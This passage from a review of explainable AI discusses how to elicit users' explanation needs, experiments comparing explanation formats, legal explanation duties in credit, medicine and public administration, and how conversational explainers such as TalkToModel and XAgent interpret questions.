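All of these studies depend on people saying what they want to know, which they often cannot do. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that assessed infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. When its developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust it, the clinicians struggled to think about AI in the abstract, and busy ones found the questions an interruption. One alternative the developers considered was to use the system in the clinic and see what explanations people began to request.

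Giving people a list of questions changes what they ask for. In a survey of 11 people with experience of IVF, Sivaprasad and colleagues found that nobody asked about the model's reasoning in their own words, but six chose that topic from a list. One participant had mentioned the model's accuracy before seeing the list, and eight picked either its performance or its data from it. Schmude and colleagues gave their participants a shortened version of the question bank halfway through. Most questions about training data came only after that, though participants had already asked about errors and limitations unprompted.

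The list may have reminded people of something they cared about but couldn't put into words, or it may have given them the idea. We can't tell which from these studies. In Schmude and colleagues' interviews, one participant who read the question about the data a system "was trained on" didn't understand what "trained" meant. Several others said at the end that they hadn't grasped everything important about the system, but couldn't say what was missing. An applicant who doesn't know that models learn from past cases is unlikely to ask whose cases they were, so a system that only answers questions may never tell them.

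Written descriptions of a system in use give people something more concrete to respond to than an abstract interview does. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 participants read 12 step-by-step accounts of people using software and marked where they would want an explanation. The researchers identified 153 needs, and their number and type differed considerably between systems. The study covered software in general rather than predictions, and participants still had to imagine what they would want.

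Researchers still use the original question bank. *SimXAI* (2026), a user study of conversational explainers, gave participants questions to ask that covered several of the bank's categories. Supplying the questions makes systems easier to compare, but it can't reveal questions missing from the bank.

### Several explanations for one intent

Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, expect people to want more than one answer to a question, which a table pairing each question with one method does not provide. Their intent-fulfilment framework starts from five reasons for seeking an explanation: to learn how well a system performs, to find out what to do about its output, to check that it complies with rules or principles, to understand how it reaches decisions, and to find its faults. The framework links each intent to a set of questions, and each question to one recommended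 explanation and often several follow-ups.

A follow-up can complement the recommended explanation, replace it or validate it. Suppose the loan applicant asks why their score is low and receives the three SHAP values. A short text on how to read the values would complement them. A comparison with similar past applicants could replace them if the applicant found them unhelpful. The system could validate them by running a second attribution method.

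This kind of validation is less conclusive than it sounds, because two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as SHAP and erasure did for the applicant. A mismatch would therefore not discredit the SHAP values, and it might leave the applicant more confused.

Wijekoon and colleagues tested the framework with 54 university-educated participants, who played loan applicants and questioned a chatbot. For 25 of them, the chatbot gave only the recommended explanation for each question. The other 29 could also ask for follow-ups. This second group spent about 18 minutes with the chatbot on average, compared with 12.5 for the first, and generally answered six questions about their satisfaction with the explanations more positively. The questionnaire did not test whether they understood the decision any better. The chatbot with follow-ups also automatically added explanatory text to every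 explanation, so the higher ratings may be due as much to that text as to the choice of follow-ups.

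## Text, charts and rules: how much presentation matters

Experiments on formats often change more than one thing at once, as Wijekoon and colleagues' did. To find out whether text works better than a chart, an experimenter has to put the same content in both, but many experiments change the content as well. Many also ask people how well they understood instead of testing them, and people who feel they understand don't always answer questions correctly.

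### The same numbers as a chart and as text

The QCancer algorithm estimates a patient's risk of cancer. When researchers showed British GPs a chart of how much each feature counted towards an estimate, the GPs' trust in the algorithm did not improve. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simpler attribution method or plain text would do better.

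The simpler method was Occlusion-1, a form of erasure that resets one feature at a time to a baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old of the patient's sex. One fictional patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, had an estimated risk of 31.9%. According to Occlusion-1, difficulty swallowing raised that risk by 30.8 percentage points.

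Each of these figures is easy to put into words, but they don't add up. The six effects listed for this patient total 108 points, more than three times the risk itself, because erasure counts joint effects more than once. The loan applicant's erasure figures sum to −0.26 (−0.24 − 0.14 + 0.12), but the score is only 0.18 below the average.

Rago and colleagues ran one study with 94 members of the public and another with 69 medical students. Each participant rated explanations for four fictional patients. Two were SHAP charts and two came from Occlusion-1, which half the participants saw as charts and half as sentences. The Occlusion-1 charts and sentences contained the same numbers and came with the same instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of format. Comparing the SHAP charts with the Occlusion-1 charts isolates the effect of content. These were the average ratings of understanding,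 on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

The public rated the sentences about a point higher than the chart of the same numbers, a statistically significant difference. The choice of method made no difference to them when both explanations were charts. The medical students rated the Occlusion-1 charts and sentences about equally. They rated both above the SHAP charts, but only the difference between the sentences and the SHAP charts was statistically significant.

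The two studies also had different results on trust. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 sentences more than the SHAP charts, but the two differed in both content and format. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 charts more than the SHAP charts, which suggests that content mattered to them. Neither group's trust differed significantly between the Occlusion-1 sentences and charts. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, but their evidence for an effect of format alone is one rating from one group.

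The ratings are also weak evidence of what people understood. In a separate test, participants had to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options, so guessing would give 25% correct. Only the medical students judging Occlusion-1 did reliably better, at about 39%, and the two methods didn't differ significantly in either study. The researchers pooled the results for charts and sentences, so the test can't show whether text helped.

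Content did affect comprehension in another experiment. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reported that people were more likely to correctly understand what an explanation stated when it showed feature importance or a map of the model's decisions than when it gave a counterfactual or the model's structure.

Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text because they saw no short, faithful way to put its averaging into words. The public's preference for sentences may therefore not extend to SHAP. The first section could describe the applicant's score in a sentence because it reported the direction of the SHAP shares without explaining where they come from.

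### Formats for a practical task

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, measured what people could do with explanations of Bayesian optimisation. This method looks for the best settings of a machine or program by trying some out, modelling the results and using that model to choose what to try next. Engineers who use it need to know which of the suggested settings to adjust. In the experiment, 213 people had five attempts to soft-boil each egg in a simulated cooking machine by adjusting settings such as the altitude and the egg's starting temperature.

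Participants first cooked three eggs with only the suggested settings, then three more with an explanation. One group of 71 saw a bar chart, another saw rules that gave a range for each setting worth changing, and a third saw sentences that GPT-4 had written from the same kind of rules. The rules and sentences had the same content. The bar chart also marked which settings to change, but its content differed somewhat because the length of each bar showed how much that setting was likely to affect the result.

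People succeeded with 54% of the eggs when they had an explanation and 29% when they did not. Their average total on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, a statistically significant increase. The three formats did not differ significantly in trust, success, number of attempts, self-rated understanding or workload.

Practice may account for part of the gain, because participants always judged the eggs without an explanation first. The result for formats is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. With 71 people per group, a comparison of two formats would probably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one.

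The task may also have left little room for format to matter. Advice to set an egg's temperature between 32 and 34 degrees is easy to follow whether it is written as a rule or a sentence. A SHAP chart is harder to read because the reader has to know what average the bars start from. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) examined whether features such as word length affect how people interpret another kind of display, highlighted words, and proposed bar charts as one remedy for visual bias.

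### Adding text to a chart

A bank can show a chart and text together by having a language model write a commentary on the chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such commentaries with 128 people and seven types of visualisation, including two kinds of SHAP plot and a heatmap of a circuit board. Everyone saw all seven both with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. The text came first in half the design and second in the other half, to balance out order effects.

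On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26. Perceived understanding improved for every visualisation, by between 0.19 and 0.53, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Fifty-three participants failed at least one attention or honesty check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

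These gains are in ratings. Participants did not have to answer questions about the charts, so the experiment does not show that they understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. Each commentary had six parts, but participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so some may have just skimmed it.

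The experiment did not hold content constant either. Each commentary explained how to read the visualisation, interpreted it and added an example or analogy. The circuit-board commentary also cited an earlier study in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result could make someone trust the system even if they still couldn't read the heatmap.

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, built a tool that gives a language model more to work with. Along with the SHAP values and chart, developers can supply a plain name and description for each feature, the purpose of the prediction and the type of reader, general or expert. Five lay people and two doctors compared three explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. Their average ratings of how understandable these were, out of 5, were as follows:

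| Explanation | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with text written without the added context | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with ContextualSHAP text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

Lay people rated the contextual text 1.73 points higher than the chart alone, while the doctors rated it 0.95 points higher. The doctors had given the chart a higher rating than lay people did, and said they preferred short, focused text. Experts may need less text, but a sample of seven is too small to establish this. The team also generated the text for general readers, so the comparison does not show whether the expert setting would have suited the doctors better.

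Added text can also add errors. In one example, the tool said a patient's high level of a liver enzyme was possibly due to alcohol use, which SHAP values cannot show. During development, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the individual's prediction. With that mistake, the loan applicant would be told they had scored 0.60, the average, instead of 0.42. Dwiyanti and colleagues then defined both terms in the model's instructions, but they did not measure how often it still made mistakes.

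### Features that people recognise

Clear sentences are little help to someone who doesn't understand the features they mention. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, addressed this by changing which features the model uses. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one of customer records for predicting who would leave a telecoms company and one of medical measurements for predicting who smoked.

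The team then built two models from each dataset, one using the five most informative features and the other using the five that people understood best from a slightly longer list of informative features. For the medical dataset, the second model used age and weight in place of two blood-test results. The team turned SHAP values from both models into sentences by the same procedure, so the explanations differed in content but not in format.

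When 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, the version with more familiar features did not score significantly differently from the other. Another 60 people saw both versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They had an estimated 65% chance of choosing the version with more familiar features for the telecoms data, and 72% for the medical data. A direct comparison can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss, but it still measures preference rather than understanding.

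The choice between the two sets of five features hardly affected accuracy, which was about 75% in all four models. But an earlier version of the medical model reached 83% with all 24 features, so cutting to five may have lowered accuracy more than the choice of which five to keep. The bank could instead keep its model and add a sentence on how it calculates a debt ratio.

### Fitting the presentation to the reader

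These results give some support to showing different readers different presentations, but a system still needs a way to decide who gets which. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive systems as ones that change automatically, using a model of the user or the task. This model can come from a fixed profile, such as a person's age or job, or from the person's behaviour. A system can also let users choose what they see.

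The evidence for detailed fixed profiles is weak. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people review an AI system's decisions about which online comments were toxic. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, which highlighted the ten most important words in a comment and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants then answered 12 questions about the system. Only age and the personality trait of openness to new ideas were related to their scores. Older participants and those more open to new ideas scored lower. Together, age and personality accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

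Previous experience with AI made no detectable difference, but nearly all participants rated theirs between 1 and 4 out of 10. The result therefore suggests that lay people don't need separate versions based on their gender or personality, but it does not show that novices and experts can share one. Nimmo and colleagues also did not vary the explanation, so they could not test whether a tailored one would help.

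Even when a system tailors its text, readers may not notice. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used language models to adapt explanations of task plans to readers such as AI experts and non-experts. People matched the explanations to the intended type of reader 49.8% of the time in a construction example and 62.4% in an agricultural one.

Letting people choose a format avoids guessing at their needs, and Chakraborty and colleagues recommend following users' preferences because the format made no difference to performance in their experiment. But in a study by Szymanski and colleagues, cited by Rago and colleagues, lay users preferred visual explanations even though they misinterpreted them more often than text. A bank that offers the applicant a choice should therefore also check what they have understood.

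In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026), 122 people first wrote about four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Software used their writing to estimate which kinds of information, such as price or travel, each person emphasised. The participants later read explanations of recommended events, such as a concert. The explanation for each event contained the same six sentences for everyone, and only their order varied.

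People answered 86.5% of questions about the explanation correctly when its order followed their own earlier emphasis, 66.0% when it followed another participant's, and 63.9% when it followed the average of everyone else's. They answered 73.0% correctly when a language model chose the order using their profile and the details of the event. Unlike most of the experiments on presentation, this one held content and wording constant and tested what people had taken in.

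A gain of 20 percentage points from reordering six sentences is surprisingly large, and other researchers need to repeat the experiment. The questions came after the text had disappeared, so they tested memory as well as comprehension. They also covered the recommended events, whereas the applicant needs to understand how a model reached a score. The bank would also have to get suitable writing from the applicant first.

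Munduku and Negre did not compare this method with letting people state their preferences. They fixed each profile before the explanations began, so the software did not adapt during use. None of these experiments compares fixed profiles, users' own choices and adaptation to behaviour during use. Designers have better grounds for a simple default that users can change than for an elaborate system of profiles.

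Unfamiliar charts shown to novices should probably include text by default. The applicant's SHAP chart needs one sentence giving the average score of 0.60 and the approval threshold of 0.50, and another explaining that the bars show how far each feature moved the score from that average. A general essay on credit scoring would add length without helping the applicant read the chart. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and made them less satisfied.

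The same review cites a smaller study in which people preferred too many explanations to too few. More detail should therefore be available to those who want it, while people who already know the chart or have to decide quickly can start with the short version.

"Expert" is too broad a label for deciding what to cut. The medical students presumably knew what difficulty swallowing meant, but they did no better than chance at identifying what SHAP percentages measured. A doctor may therefore need the sentence on how to read the chart but not a description of each symptom. A data scientist who knows SHAP but has never worked in a hospital would need the reverse. A loan officer at the bank could likewise do without the definition of a debt ratio but should still get the sentence about the average score.

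## How the setting limits the choice of format

The format that readers understand best may still be unusable where they need it. A doctor may have no time for a conversation, and a bank may have to put its reasons in writing. These limits differ widely between four common settings:

| | Credit | Medicine | Courts and public administration | Model development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainee | The refused applicant | A doctor | The person affected, and whoever hears their appeal | The bank's developer |
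| Time available | Days or weeks | Minutes | Until the deadline for an appeal | Hours or days, over many cases |
| Decision to make | Contest the refusal, or change something and reapply | Test, treat, refer or wait | Accept the decision or challenge it | Release, repair or withdraw the model |
| Cost of error | A lost loan, or months spent on the wrong remedy | A missed illness or needless treatment | A lost benefit, a fine or prison | The same fault in every application |
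| Record to keep | The reasons given and the data behind them | The estimate and what the doctor did about it | The facts, the rule and the reasons | The model version, data and settings, so that a colleague can rerun the test |

### Credit in the United States

Regulation B, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes it, requires a US lender that refuses a loan to send the applicant a written adverse-action notice. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Electronic notices count if they meet the conditions of the E-Sign Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025). A phone call is not enough, even for someone who applied by phone.

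Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to announce its decision. It must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must be factors that it actually scored. It can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

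The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The invented bank could therefore give its reasons as "length of credit history" and "debt ratio", without stating the score, the threshold or the direction of either effect. The applicant would not learn that a debt ratio of 35% would have led to approval.

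The commentary also describes two ways to select the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. This wording suits older scorecards, which have separate points for each factor. A gradient boosting model has no such points, so the lender needs a method such as SHAP to work out how much each factor contributed to the score.

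The comparison group can affect the reasons an applicant is given. If most applicants who only just passed also had short credit histories, a rejected applicant's short history would explain little of the gap between that applicant and the group. If the model used three features, the reasons would probably all still fit on the notice, but with 50, the choice of group could determine which four the applicant sees.

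### Credit in the European Union

EU law puts more weight on what the applicant can do with an explanation. In the leading case, a mobile operator refused a woman in Austria, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

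An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that would have produced the same values. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right's main purpose is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

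The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the company has to explain how it reached the real one. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see.

The judgment adds that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual or an ICE curve provides this. But CK must also be able to tell which of her data the company used, so the invented bank should list credit history, debt ratio and income even if its counterfactual changes only the debt ratio.

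The same counterfactual would not satisfy the US rule on its own, because it leaves out the short credit history, which was a principal reason for the refusal. The US list of factors alone would probably not give an EU applicant enough information to contest the decision. Both sets of rules constrain the content more than the format. The US rule requires a written explanation but no particular layout. The GDPR requires plain language and a concise, accessible form, but doesn't specify whether to use a letter, a chart or a conversation.

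This GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it could apply if a loan officer made the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

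Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as Leaseurope, a trade association, points out. However, the amended Act leaves it unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for this right. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, kept that date but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that legislators could have postponed the article too.

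Under the same amendments, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly, so existing models may remain exempt for longer. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert, so some people may not know they have anything to ask about. For now, the GDPR gives the applicant the firmer right. Proposed changes to the GDPR are still in the legislative process, and usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

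### Medicine

A doctor with a patient in the room has to decide what to do within minutes. Most of Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviewees, who included doctors, wanted fast answers, and the two doctors in Dwiyanti and colleagues' study wanted short ones. This suggests showing a brief explanation automatically and providing more detail on request.

The explanation also has to be about the individual patient. A ranking of symptoms across all patients would not help a GP much in assessing the fictional smoker described by Rago and colleagues. A single line could give the estimated cancer risk of 31.9% and name difficulty swallowing as the main reason. Without that symptom the estimate would be 1.1%, so the GP should first check that the patient really has it.

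A longer exchange is more practical before a difficult case conference or during training. A 2026 study compared a chat with a dashboard in healthcare. Whichever format is used, the patient's notes should include the estimate and the main reason as the doctor saw them, because a software update could change both.

### Courts and public administration

Courts and public agencies have to give reasons that people can challenge. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) illustrates the danger of opaque models with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used such a model to identify likely fraud, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Officials then penalised families it had flagged and told them to repay their benefits.

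An explanation of one family's score might not have revealed the bias. If the model had inferred nationality from other features, the family would have seen only those features. An auditor would have had to compare many families to find the pattern. Each family still needed reasons for its own case that it could dispute.

Lawyers commonly give such reasons by citing precedents or rules. In Prajescu and Confalonieri's example, a driver is fined for not stopping at a red light. An explanation from precedent might cite another driver who did the same and was also fined, or one who stopped and was not fined. The driver can object that their case differs from the precedent in an important way. This resembles argument in common-law courts, where earlier decisions bind later ones.

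An explanation based on a rule, or norm, would state that any driver who fails to stop at a red light must pay a fine. Such explanations suit civil-law systems, which rely more on written codes. A rule shows directly where the boundary lies, whereas readers of precedents have to infer it. But it is hard to extract rules from past cases in a form that software can use.

Prajescu and Confalonieri favour computational argumentation because legal rules have exceptions and people dispute them. They describe how to represent a precedent as three rules: one that favours the plaintiff, one that favours the defendant and one that decides which of them prevails. Suppose a driver crossed a red light to let an ambulance pass, and the law has an exception for emergencies. The driver could dispute whether the light was red, whether the exception applies to them, or whether it overrides the general rule.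 A SHAP chart cannot represent the last two objections, but a set of arguments can, and researchers have developed formal ways to contest a prediction using such arguments.

This makes arguments a natural format for presenting legal reasons, but it does not show that judges or defendants would understand arguments better than other formats. Prajescu and Confalonieri list tests in real judicial settings as future work.

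Legal arguments can also be unfaithful to the model. For example, an agency might cite a valid rule for demanding money back when the model flagged the family for an unrelated reason. The agency should therefore record both the legal grounds for its decision and the model's role in it, which is close to what Article 86 requires. Under the July 2026 amendments, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply with the Act by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

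### Model development

Developers rarely need an explanation of one case for its own sake. They look for faults that affect many cases, so they run the same test on thousands of applicants, change the model and repeat the test. Reading a letter or a set of arguments for each applicant would take far too long. Better formats are plots that show many applicants at once, tables that developers can sort, and code that repeats the analysis.

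A conversational explainer could still save a developer time at the start. For example, the developer could ask for all refused applicants with high incomes without writing the query. But the developer needs to see the query that the software ran, because it might select incomes above the average when the developer meant the top tenth. The developer also needs to run exactly the same query on the next version of the model.

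### The problem of auditing a conversation

The need for a reliable record counts against free conversation in all four settings. For example, when the applicant asks why their score is low, a conversational explainer might mention only the short credit history. That answer would be defective as a US adverse-action notice because it omits the debt ratio, although on Hilton's account it could be a good answer, since it gives the most important cause and leaves room for a follow-up.

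Two applicants with identical data could receive different reasons from a conversational system because they worded their questions differently. An auditor can check a standard letter once, but would have to check each conversation separately. Repeating a conversation may not reproduce the original explanation, because a language model's output is usually partly random, earlier messages affect later replies, and a supplier may update the model between the complaint and the audit.

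A transcript records what the applicant read but not whether it was true. To let an auditor check that, the bank also has to store the explanation method, its settings and comparison group, the numbers it produced, and the versions of the scoring model and the language model. The auditor can then run SHAP again and compare the result with the chatbot's reply, even if the chatbot would now word it differently.

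The bank could instead limit the chatbot to prewritten replies with the applicant's figures filled in. These would be much easier to audit, but they wouldn't answer unexpected questions, such as why loans repaid abroad don't count toward the score. The bank would do better to put everything the law requires in a fixed letter and offer the conversation as an extra.

In the EU, the chatbot must also make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). It does not apply to customer service staff who use AI to help them answer.

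### Choosing a format step by step

The bank can choose a format by answering six questions in order. Liao and colleagues' design process starts from users' questions. In this version, the bank first identifies what people have to do next, then rules out formats that don't fit the setting. The table applies the six questions to the loan applicant and the bank's model developer.

| Step | Loan applicant | Model developer |
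|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is asking? | Someone who knows their own finances but may not know any statistics | Someone who can read SHAP charts and write code |
| 2. What must they do next? | Contest the refusal, or change something and reapply | Decide whether to release the model |
| 3. Which question does this raise? | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would win approval? | Does a short credit history cost more when debts are heavy, and should it? |
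| 4. Which method answers it? | SHAP for the reasons, and a counterfactual limited to what the applicant can change | ICE curves for many applicants, then repayment records |
| 5. Which format fits the setting? | A letter, with a conversation as an extra | Curves on one plot, with the code to redraw them |
| 6. How will the bank test it? | Ask readers what follows from the letter | Hide a fault in a copy of the model |

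The applicant needs two methods because they have two questions. Neither question calls for a chart, and the bank needs a written record, so a letter is the simplest choice. Its main paragraph could read:

"Your application scored 0.42, and we approve scores of 0.50 or above. The main reasons were your short credit history and your debt ratio of 45%. With a debt ratio of 35% and no other changes, you would have scored 0.53 and we would have approved the loan. A debt ratio of 40% would not have been enough. We calculated the score from your credit history, debt ratio and income."

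The bank would add the details that local law requires, such as the name of its regulator in the US, and explain how to correct the data or ask for a person to review the decision.

To test the letter, the bank should give it to people who have not seen it before and ask them questions with definite answers, because readers can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it. Would a debt ratio of 40% have been enough? Was income one of the reasons for the refusal? Does the letter guarantee approval next year at 35%? The answer to all three is no. If many readers get the last question wrong, the bank should add that the advice applies only to the current model.

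SHAP is the wrong method for the developer because it gives credit history a single share of the score, which hides how the effect of credit history depends on the debt ratio. The developer can instead plot how the score changes with credit history for 1,000 applicants and colour each curve by debt ratio. If the curves are steeper for applicants with high debt ratios, the model penalises the combination of poor credit history and high debt.

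The curves can't show whether borrowers with short credit histories and heavy debts really default more often than the two factors would suggest separately. The developer has to check that against repayment records. The bank has those records only for people it lent money to, so it will have the least evidence about the kind of applicant it usually refuses.

To test the format, the bank could alter a copy of the model so that it ignores any debt ratio above 60%, and ask several developers to look for faults. Some would use the plots and others a conversational explainer. The bank would then compare how many in each group found the fault, how long they took and how many false alarms they raised. If the curves show the fault but developers overlook it, the bank should change the format. If the curves don't show it, the bank has to go back to step 4 and choose another method.

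## How a conversational explainer works

A bank's conversational explainer has two parts. One contains the scoring model and the explanation methods, such as SHAP and a counterfactual search. The other, the conversational layer, turns the applicant's words into a request to those methods and the result back into words. Designs differ mainly in how they build this layer.

### One question, step by step

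Suppose the applicant asks what they would have scored with a debt ratio of 40%, and the chatbot answers 0.48. They then type, "What if it was 35?" This question leaves out the feature, the unit and the application.

The software first has to determine whether it needs a function, meaning code that queries the scoring model or runs an explanation method. It could define "debt ratio" without one, but only the scoring model can provide a new score. Because the user asked "what if", the software chooses a function that recalculates the score, rather than SHAP or a counterfactual search. That function needs three values, called arguments: the application, the feature to change and its new value. The software gets the application from the earlier messages, which also show that "it" means the debt ratio and that 35 is a percentage. The function then sends the altered application to the scoring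 model, which returns 0.53. The software might reply, "With a debt ratio of 35% and no other changes, you would have scored 0.53 and we would have approved the loan."

If the applicant had opened the conversation with "What if it was 35?", the software would have had to ask what "it" meant. The whole loop looks like this, in a simplified version of the algorithm in *SimXAI*:

```
answer(question, history, functions):
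    if the question needs no function:
        return a reply from the language model's own knowledge
    f = the function that fits the question and the history
    arguments = the values for f that the question supplies
    while f still lacks a value:
        look for the value in the history
        if it is not there:
            ask the user, and add the answer to the history
    result = f(arguments)
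    return the result in words
```

Some questions need more than one function. If the applicant asks whether paying off their car loan would have been enough, the software has to calculate the new debt ratio before it can request a score. *Show Me How* (2025) describes agents that handle this by feeding each result back to the language model, which then calls another function or replies.

### Trained parsers and templates

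TalkToModel, the system by Slack and colleagues, translates each question into a small programming language. The applicant's question would become something like `filter id 17 and change debt_ratio set 35 and likelihood`, which finds application 17, sets its debt ratio to 35 and reports the probability of approval. A grammar lists the permitted operations and feature names.

To train the translator, or parser, the developers wrote sample questions with gaps, which software fills with feature names and values from the dataset. This typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, which the developers use to train T5, a language model. As T5 writes a command, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar, so the command always runs, although it may be the wrong one. The best version of T5 got the whole command right for 63.5% of test questions about German credit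 data and 76.8% of those about diabetes. For questions that combined operations in a way missing from the training data, the figures fell to 44.6% and 51.2%.

TalkToModel handles follow-up questions with operations that retrieve the last group of cases or the last analysis. These operations can fail to resolve even a simple "it". In an example from *SimXAI*, a user asks what a diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50 and set the patient's body mass index to 105.

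TalkToModel also chooses the method for answering "why" questions, as most of the practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed had wanted. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, then picks the method whose top-ranked features change the prediction most when slightly altered. The test covers only half of the features, rounded down, so with the bank's three features it would check only the top one. All methods that put credit history first would then score about the same, even if they disagreed about income and the debt ratio. TalkToModel breaks such ties by choosing the method whose rankings change least when the input changes slightly.

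*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted this design to models that classify text. One small trained model identifies the type of request, or intent, and another picks out details such as a case number. The system treats "this sample" as the last case mentioned, and it asks for clarification when a necessary detail is missing or several intents seem likely. It interpreted 79% to 84% of the questions from a user study exactly right. GPT-Neo, a language model about 25 times larger that was only given examples in its prompt, got 67% to 73% exactly right.

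XAgent, which Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022) introduced in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, matches each question to one of 73 reference questions from Liao and colleagues' question bank. A table then links the reference question to a source for the answer. A "why" question leads to SHAP, a "why not" question leads to a counterfactual search, and a question about how far a value can move leads to Anchors, which finds conditions under which the prediction stays the same. Fifty of the 73 questions need no explanation method. A what-if question, for instance, only needs a new prediction. The paper found no suitable method for explaining why a model doesn't use a certain feature, such as the applicant's foreign loans.

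XAgent matched 72% of test questions correctly, and 85% when the test included only questions that need an explanation method. Most of the test questions were paraphrases by GPT-3, so real users' wording might be harder to match. This first version also treated every question as complete. The 2024 version, which Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert describe in *XAgent*, stores the application, asks for missing details and suggests similar questions when it can't find a good match. Even so, in another example from *SimXAI*, when XAgent tells a user that they will not get a loan and the user asks "Why?", it apologises for not being sure what they mean.

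TalkToModel, InterroLang and the first XAgent write most of their replies by filling in templates. The software copies the number directly from the function's output into the sentence, so the reply can't contain a different number. A template can also show how the software interpreted the question. TalkToModel's mistaken reply showed that the system had set the body mass index to 105, so an attentive user could have noticed the error.

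But developers have to prepare operations, training questions and replies for each new kind of request. *Conversational Explanations* points out that template-based systems can handle only a limited set of predefined queries, and Feldhus and colleagues admit that templates make a conversation less natural. The 2024 XAgent tries to make the wording more natural by having the language model Llama-2 rewrite each completed template, with instructions to add and omit nothing. Llama-2 also defines terms from its own knowledge, because Nguyen and colleagues prefer an inaccurate definition to no answer. A bank should not accept that risk, since it could write its own definition of a debt ratio.

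### One language model that calls functions

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) showed that a general language model could interpret requests without special training. The model first picks an operation from a short list of all of them, then fills in the details using examples of that operation alone. With this two-step method, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) interpreted 88.2% of requests exactly right, compared with 67.2% when a grammar constrained its output. LLMCheckup still uses templates for its replies.

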